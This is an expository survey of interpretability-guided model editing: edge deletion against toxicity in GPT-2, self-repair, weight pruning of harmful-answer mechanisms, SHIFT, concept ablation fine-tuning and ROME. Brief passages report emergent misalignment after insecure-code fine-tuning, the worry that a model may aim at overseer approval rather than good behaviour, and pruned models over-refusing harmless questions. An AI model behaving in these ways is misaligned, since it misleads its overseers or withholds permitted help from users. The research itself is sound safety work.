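Once a graph shows how a network produces a behaviour, deleting edges that the behaviour depends on may stop it. In *Circuit Breaking*, an early direct attempt from 2023, Li and colleagues deleted 12 of the 11,611 edges in GPT-2 small. The edited model's continuations of toxic text were less toxic, and the model was otherwise almost unchanged.

### Defining and searching for a removal

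Li and colleagues define a behaviour as a distribution of texts $D$ that the model $M$ predicts well, meaning that its loss $\mathcal{L}(M, D)$ is below some threshold $K$. The loss is low when the model gives the actual next tokens a high probability. An edited model $M^*$ should meet two conditions, efficacy and specificity. Efficacy requires a high loss on the unwanted texts, $\mathcal{L}(M^*, D) > K$. Specificity requires that the edit does not raise the loss on any other behaviour $D'$ that has no texts in common with $D$, so $\mathcal{L}(M^*, D') \leq \mathcal{L}(M, D')$.

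To find the edges $E$ to delete from the graph $G$, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{train}}) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{behaviour}}) + \lambda R(E),$$

where $G_{-E}$ is the model without those edges. The first term keeps the loss on ordinary text low, using 10,000 samples of web pages. The second rewards a high loss on toxic text, with $\alpha$ setting how much this counts. The toxic examples were posts from a 4chan message board that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.9 out of 1. The third term penalises each deleted edge. (The formula printed for the GPT-2 experiment would reward deletions instead, which is probably a slip.)

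The search starts with the intact model and learns an edge mask that blends each node's actual value with zero or its average. The penalty $\lambda$ grows during training, so the search can first find deletions that work and then restore the edges it didn't need to delete.

The graph has 158 nodes, including the output. Deleting an edge directly changes the input to only one node, so an attention head with several functions can keep performing the others.

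### Why a cut is not a circuit

Removing a behaviour requires deleting a cut, a set of edges that interrupts every route sufficient to produce it. In the invented network where C needs only one of the two heads, A and B, the edges from A to C and from C to the output are sufficient for the answer "Paris". But deleting only the edge from A to C changes nothing, because B keeps C active. Deleting both edges into C lowers the logit difference from 4 to −2, and the network answers "Rome". If C needs both heads, a sufficient circuit must contain both edges into C, but deleting either one changes the answer.

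Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) state this as a general rule in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. The smallest faithful circuit contains all inputs of each AND gate and one input of each OR gate. The smallest set of edges whose removal disables the gates contains one input of each AND gate and all inputs of each OR gate. ACDC and EAP can miss inputs of an OR gate, so they tend to leave out edges that must be removed to disable the gate.

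If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a cut has to include at least one component of every faithful circuit. Otherwise, a complete circuit would remain. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use this relation between circuits and "blocking" sets to find smaller circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A task with many circuits can still have a small cut. For name completion in GPT-2, deleting two edges was enough.

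*Circuit Breaking* uses a mask to search directly for a cut, but the search relies on gradients, so it could still miss a saturated OR gate, as EAP does.

### Results in GPT-2

Li and colleagues made two edited models, one with 12 edges set to zero and one with 84 edges set to their averages. They compared them with three forms of fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Gradient ascent trains only for a high loss on toxic text. Joint fine-tuning also trains for a low loss on ordinary text, as the mask does. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model to be more toxic, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model's weights.

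The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 1 for the models' completions of toxic prompts. The "worst prompts" are those on which the original model's completions scored above 0.9.

| Model | Loss on toxic text | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.954 | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
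| Gradient ascent | 21.339 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.357 | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 11.817 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| 12 edges deleted | 5.027 | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges deleted | 4.895 | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |

On the worst prompts, deleting 12 edges lowered the toxicity score from 0.944 to 0.567, and deleting 84 lowered it to 0.441. Joint fine-tuning lowered it to 0.008, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. But it became incoherent after toxic text, where its loss rose from 4.617 to 7.402, meaning it typically gave the correct next token about a sixteenth of its former probability. Some of its low toxicity may reflect this incoherence, since gradient ascent wrecked the model and achieved almost as low a toxicity score.

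The figures for the worst prompts probably exaggerate the effect of the deletions. These prompts were chosen because the original model had done especially badly on them, partly by chance, so even a harmless change to the model would probably have lowered their average toxicity. Across all toxic prompts, toxicity fell by 28% with 12 edges deleted and by 38% with 84.

The paper defines efficacy as a rise in the loss on toxic text, and by that measure the deletions achieved very little. Deleting 12 edges raised the loss only from 4.954 to 5.027, and deleting 84 lowered it slightly. Li and colleagues write that the 12-edge model beats task arithmetic on every measure, but their table shows that task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more. The edited models generate less toxic text but predict other people's toxic text about as well as before. What a model generates matters more for most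 uses, so the definition may not suit the goal.

The method came closer to meeting both conditions in a much simpler network that classifies handwritten digits. Li and colleagues used 30 examples of the digit 3 and deleted 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

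### Does a restricted edit do less harm?

Li and colleagues give two reasons to prefer deletion to fine-tuning. First, a model with millions of adjustable weights can memorise a small set of bad examples without losing the general behaviour. The objective even encourages this, because its first term rewards the model for predicting ordinary training text, some of which is toxic. A mask can only switch connections off, so it has to rely on the division of labour the model has already learned. Second, fine-tuning may reorganise the model's computation and make earlier interpretability work obsolete, while deletion only removes information.

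The results give some support to the first argument. Task arithmetic reduced toxicity about as much as deleting 12 edges, but it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.163, while the deletions raised it by 0.016. The comparison with joint fine-tuning is less informative, because the fine-tuned model lost nearly all its toxicity and the edited models kept most of theirs. A fairer test would stop fine-tuning once toxicity had fallen to about 0.3 and then compare the side effects.

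The second argument is weaker. The paper notes that zeros can distort what later nodes compute. Deleting 84 edges also improved the model's predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that the mask partly adapted the model to the web pages used in the search. Later nodes can also change what they contribute in response to a deletion.

### The Hydra effect

This response, called self-repair, is the main obstacle to removing behaviour by deletion. McGrath and colleagues studied it with 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each attention layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's favoured answer, with the total effect of replacing that output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose the information they would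 have received.

The difference arose because later layers compensated for the removed one. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. From layer 14 on, the compensation was incomplete on average, so removing a layer still did some damage.

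Wang and colleagues suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the model in these experiments was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favours networks that can cope with the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and tested several model families on ordinary text. Self-repair was common but erratic. It varied widely from token to token, and sometimes removing a helpful head even improved the prediction. They identified two causes that do not involve a dormant backup:

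- A later neuron may oppose an earlier head. If the head adds 1 to a logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head costs only 0.3.
- Before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left. By a rough estimate, this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

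The 12-edge edit used zeros as replacements. Setting a head to zero can disturb the rescaling more than other replacements do, and Rushing and Nanda advise against it.

The best-measured example of self-repair is GPT-2's name-completion circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing its three name mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name movers, which oppose the name movers, account for 39% of the self-repair.

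Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one under any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model. Their method first removes the main heads, then looks for heads whose removal has become more harmful. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. It was much less accurate in twelve tests with several types of head, where its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the repair that each head actually performed.

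### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the activity of these neurons in steps rather than deleting them. The activity was normal at $\lambda = 1$, neutral between true and false at $\lambda = 0$, and matched the opposite statement at $\lambda = -1$. They then measured how much each later part of the model contributed to the verdict.

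A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing until the signal gets weak and then jump. The contributions instead followed nearly straight lines,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and the slope was negative for 52 of those 68. These 52 parts are counterweights, which oppose the main neurons' signal in the intact model and stop when that signal disappears. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the same pattern.

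The evidence comes from only two simple tasks, but it matters for planning a cut whether compensation comes from counterweights or dormant backups. Researchers might be able to identify likely counterweights before deleting anything. Ahmad and colleagues could roughly predict the size of a slope from the weights alone, by checking how closely a later part's input matched the main neuron's output. Researchers would have to find fully dormant backups by trial deletions.

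The toxicity scores in *Circuit Breaking* were measured on the edited model, so they already account for self-repair. Self-repair mainly affects the choice of which edges to delete, because ranking edges by the effect of deleting each one alone underrates those that have backups. A mask trained on many edges at once can in principle find an edge together with its backups, but only on routes that its examples activate. Li and colleagues did not test how much of the remaining toxicity came from backups and how much from routes they had never cut.

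### Later attempts at removal by pruning

Cuts found with one set of prompts may not work on others. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) used EAP to find the edges behind gender and demographic bias in GPT-2 and Llama-2. The important edges were concentrated in certain layers, but which edges mattered depended on the wording and grammar of the prompts and changed after fine-tuning.

Deleting many parts can suppress a behaviour without locating it precisely. To stop models from reciting their training data, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. They chose heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text. The number of memorised passages that the model continued word for word from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a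 measure of prediction error, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads suppressed more passages but raised perplexity to 147. The improvement may not extend to other kinds of text, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on Wikipedia text.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) made much finer cuts in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They multiplied each weight by its gradient to estimate how much setting it to zero would raise the loss on harmful answers. They excluded weights that were also important for ordinary instructions, then set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

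The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks that bypass refusals. Deleting weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and other kinds of harm. Deleting random or lower-ranked weights did not have the same effect. The models mostly kept their general abilities but followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions, such as ones about personal finance. Orgad and colleagues describe the deleted weights as necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour, so the weights form a cut rather than a circuit.

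Neither study's main experiments compare pruning with fine-tuning for the same goal, so they do not show which does less harm. In the work on harmful answers, pruning seems to depend on earlier fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training. They could weaken its ability to write harmful answers without relying on refusals only after it had been trained on preferences between good and bad answers. Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, though some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

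## Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Li and colleagues could search for edges to cut in GPT-2 because they had separate examples of toxic and ordinary text. Sometimes such separate examples aren't available. Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier can label every example correctly from gender alone, and no test on the same data would reveal this. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed reading the features inside such a classifier and deleting those that concern gender.

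They were also thinking of a problem in AI alignment. If human overseers approve of a model's behaviour in training exactly when it is good, the training data cannot distinguish a model that aims at good behaviour from one that aims at approval.

### A graph whose nodes are features

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features. They had one for each attention output, each MLP output and the residual stream after each layer. An activity vector $x$ then becomes

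$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Each error term becomes an error node, which keeps the sum exact but which nobody can read as a concept. In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in activity.

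The importance of a node is its indirect effect, the change in a metric $m$ under activation patching. The Pythia autoencoders contain about 620,000 features, far too many to patch one by one, so the researchers estimated each effect as in edge attribution patching, by multiplying a gradient by the change in the feature's strength. The gradient for feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i.$$

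This estimate takes little compute because one backward pass gives $\nabla_x m$ for all the features of an autoencoder. But it was too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so the researchers used integrated gradients with ten points.

A classifier's training examples do not come in matched pairs, so the patched value is zero and the metric is the loss on the correct label. Suppose a feature for the word "she" has strength 2 in a nurse's biography, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of strength. Deleting the feature would then raise the loss by an estimated $-0.3 \times (0 - 2) = 0.6$, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of the label "nurse" to a little over half its former value.

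The graph keeps each node whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold $T_N$. An edge from node $u$ to node $d$ gets a score for the effect of $u$ on the metric through $d$ alone, with all nodes between them held fixed:

$$\text{IE}_{u \to d} \approx \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u^{\text{patch}} - u^{\text{clean}}).$$

The graph keeps edges that score above a second threshold, $T_E$. Two neighbouring autoencoders in Pythia-70M can have more than a billion edges between them, so the thresholds largely determine whether a person can read the graph.

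Marks and colleagues first tested the method on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "does" or "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. When the nodes were neurons, about 1,500 were needed to explain half of Pythia's performance and about 50,000 to explain half of Gemma's. The comparison favours features, because the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. Deleting the error nodes in the residual stream sharply reduced the circuits' performance. The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, where many features respond to specific words that the test sentences did not contain.

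The hand-labelled circuits were smaller, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Some of their features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the end of the relative clause, and some favour one verb form. However, both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning they account for about a fifth of the models' performance.

### Deleting the gender features

The editing procedure is SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

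1. Compute the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on its own training data.
2. Read every feature in the circuit and mark those that are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the marked features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The language model stayed fixed, and the classifier was a linear layer trained on the model's activity, averaged over all the words of a biography. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, while the test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

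The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia circuit's 67 features irrelevant, based on the passages where each feature was most active and the words it made more likely. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they deleted it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In the Gemma circuit, they deleted 43 of 46 features.

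The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced test set. Accuracy on gender is the share of predictions that match the person's gender when "nurse" counts as "woman", so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy on profession.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
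|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features deleted | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
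| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, though it never used a labelled male nurse or female professor. Retraining on the biased data did not bring the bias back, presumably because the features that had carried it were still set to zero. Retraining was essential in Gemma. Without it, accuracy on the worst group was 50.0%, far below the keyword classifier's 86.7%. The keyword classifier represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure".

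Editing neurons worked much less well, even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. The neurons that mattered most for gender also carried information about profession. The researchers abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

### What the result depends on

SHIFT depends on a person's judgement of what each feature means. In a survey, raters gave the most important features for the biography task 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons. But the raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they tended to name a feature's topic and overlook its grammatical role. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators. In Gemma, they also set aside features that are active mainly on the start-of-text marker because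 these are hard to interpret, even though they can have large effects. A person judging the features would miss a cue that passes through these features or through error nodes.

The features to delete can be chosen automatically if someone has already named the bias, but the best rule for choosing them can vary with the bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, deleted features in the larger Gemma-2-9B to reduce demographic stereotypes. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognise the demographics of names. For bias about education, choosing by correlation worked better.

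SHIFT's four steps do not require the graph's edges. The person reads and deletes features one at a time, so a list of the most influential features would work just as well. The biography result therefore supports using features as the units for editing, but it is not evidence that the edges between them are correct.

The task may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 10 of the 55 deleted Pythia features belong to the embedding, the model's initial representation of each word. Deleting only these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% for the worst group, close to the full edit's 88.5% and 76.0%. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

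The post reports that an even simpler method worked as well as SHIFT with retraining. It removes pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies, then trains a classifier on an early layer of Pythia. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% for the worst group. This method requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant to discover that. But when the cue consists of individual words, a list of the words that most influence the classifier might also reveal it, without an autoencoder.

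The post blames the dataset rather than the method. It says later tests, including the SAEBench benchmark, had promising results on more complex data, but in settings that were still fairly artificial. It suggests harder tests in which the cue would not be a short list of words, such as improving a deception detector or removing sycophancy from a reward model (the model that scores answers during training).

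### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the wrong cue. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent the learning. The researcher chooses directions that stand for an unwanted concept and removes them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, at right angles and of length 1, later layers receive

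$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

instead of the activity $h$. Writing more strongly along a blocked direction cannot lower the loss, because the signal never reaches the later layers, so training has to fit the examples in another way. The finished model runs without the block.

One test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. CAFT lowered this to 2.4% with autoencoder features and to 0.5% with principal components, a simpler method that finds the directions along which activity varies most.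 Success on the trained task, measured as the share of code that was vulnerable, fell from 93.9% to 87.3% with autoencoder features and to 84.8% with principal components.

Both versions need someone to label the unwanted directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning twice. In the first run they train normally and take the strongest single pattern in each matrix of weight changes, given by an output direction $u$ and an input direction $v$. They then discard that model and train again, removing the pattern from every gradient $g$:

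$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^{\top} \rangle\, uv^{\top}.$$

The model can still use whatever it already represented along these directions, but training can hardly increase its reliance on them. The method assumes that the unwanted trait appears in the same form in nearly all the examples, while the task varies. After three passes through the insecure code, the model gave no misaligned answers and scored 92.3% on the task. The two CAFT scores appear to come from the earlier publication rather than a new run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

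Other tests of blocking have had mixed results. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned a medical text classifier while blocking selected autoencoder features. Blocking features for artefacts in the data improved its predictions, while blocking an equal number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the benefit depended on which features were blocked. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used CAFT for a different purpose, to reduce the traces of the training topic that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's internal activity. Blocking five directions reduced these traces modestly, but substantial traces remained in every model.

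### Ablation at inference and in training

A researcher can also set features to zero only at inference, when the finished model is producing answers. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) found a large difference between doing this and setting them to zero during training. Enkhbayar fine-tuned small language models on vulnerable code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The warnings hardly helped. A model trained on such examples wrote vulnerable code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning.

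Enkhbayar then selected four autoencoder features that were more active when the model wrote vulnerable code. Clamping these features to zero at inference still left 88% of the outputs vulnerable. The rate was 0% when the features were clamped during fine-tuning, and general coding ability declined only modestly. Enkhbayar attributes the failure at inference to other routes that make up for the missing features, much as in self-repair.

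The contrast is large, but the experiment has gaps. The rate of zero is lower than the 16.7% before fine-tuning, so the training seems to have done more than block the bad examples. The paper does not report results for the same training with no features clamped, or with four random ones clamped. It covers only code, and only models of up to 3 billion parameters. The rates in the main comparison are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition.

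Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one experiment they fine-tuned it on subtly wrong medical advice, aiming to confine the bad advice to medical questions. In another they used politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit and measured how often the model then gave right-leaning answers on other political topics. Both forms of ablation used directions found without labels. The two task scores run from 0 to 5, with higher being better.

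| Method | Misaligned answers, non-medical questions | Medical task score | Right-leaning answers | Financial advice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Ablation in training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Ablation at inference | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| Pattern removed from gradients | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

Ablation at inference removed more of the unwanted behaviour than ablation in training did, but in the medical experiment it seriously damaged the model, which refused 65 of 800 general questions and engaged with only 33% of the medical ones. The financial scores are a weak measure of success, since the model scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning and every fine-tuned version scored worse.

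These results are compatible if the outcome depends on how much of the behaviour passes through the chosen directions. The four features may have contributed little to the vulnerable code, which would explain why deleting them at inference changed almost nothing. The direction behind the bad medical advice apparently carried a great deal, including what the model needed to answer medical questions at all. Blocking a direction during training can fail for a different reason, because the model can learn the same cue along other directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw signs of this in the insecure-code experiment when they removed a labelled direction from the gradients and misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two.

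## Locating knowledge in a model before changing it

Localisation means finding where a model computes something before trying to change it. This seems sensible because deleting a direction or an edge removes only the part of a behaviour that depends on it. A 2022 method for rewriting single facts appeared to confirm the value of localisation, but several later experiments found that edits can work equally well elsewhere in the model.

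### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked which internal states of GPT-2 XL carry a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. They recorded every internal state as the model read "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". They then reran the prompt with random noise added to the vectors for the tower's name, and restored one recorded state at a time, at one layer and one token. They measured each state's importance by how much restoring it raised the probability of "Seattle".

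Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks accounted for most of this recovery, with an effect at that token of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

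### Rewriting one fact

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix in one MLP block. It treats the block's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory in which a key vector $k$, representing a subject, retrieves a value vector $Wk$, representing what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$. Run the model on "Space Needle" after various random beginnings, and average the activity of the block's neurons at the last token of the name.
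2. Find the value $v_*$. Use gradient descent to search for a block output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by any other key $k$ gives the side effect of the edit:

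$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\, \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

For the Space Needle's key, the fraction is 1 and the output becomes exactly $v_*$. If the fraction for another tower's key is 0.1, its output moves a tenth as far in the same direction. The matrix $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that many keys share, which limits the damage to other facts.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to edit into a model. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, and the last column shows how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects.

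| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning also changed only one layer, so the table shows that ROME edits a layer well, but not that tracing identified the right layer. To check this, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at many layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, within the region that tracing had highlighted. However, they averaged these results over many facts.

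ROME also changes only one fact at a time and in one direction, so a prompt for Seattle's iconic landmark needs a separate edit.

### Tracing hardly predicts where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, traced each one, and used ROME to overwrite it at each of nine layers. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after an edit, its score is

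$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}.$$

Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing scores. Tracing alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to only 94.8%.

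One reason tracing did not predict edit success is that ROME's edits mostly succeeded. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But tracing was equally poor at predicting how well edits carried over to paraphrases and how well they left similar subjects unaffected. The result also held for GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that might depend more on location, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject's name, a task that closely resembles tracing but has little practical use.

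Hase and colleagues' explanation is that layers add information to the residual stream step by step, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues still see some use in tracing, since it correctly identified the last token of the subject as the place to edit. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information, which is a different question from where to intervene.

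If edits work in many places, a successful edit is weak evidence that the researcher has found where the model stores something. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location. In an example where the usual evidence for a location looked strong, they found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model.

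### Removing facts where the model looks them up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed the doubts about causal tracing but attributed the problem to the kind of localisation used. Methods that measure only effects on the output tend to select the parts of the model that turn a recalled fact into an answer. Changing those parts may stop the model from giving the fact in answer to one type of question but leave it available to others. Guo and colleagues instead targeted the earlier MLP layers where the model looks up the fact.

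To find these layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activity after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they used path patching to find the parts that write the answer, and then the MLP blocks that feed those parts. They fine-tuned only the selected parts, using the same number of trainable weights for the lookup, output-tracing and random selections.

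The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training a model to forget the sport of every basketball player. Low numbers are better in the first and third columns. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Parts updated | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
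| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After the update guided by attribution patching, the model never named the right sport on the original prompt but chose it in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. Updating either the lookup layers or the whole model removed the answer in both formats, pushing multiple-choice accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. The whole-model update did only slightly more damage elsewhere than the lookup-layer update. The random selection barely worked, perhaps partly because of its training settings. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended heavily on which parts were updated, but they tuned it only for causal tracing, the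 lookup layers and the whole model.

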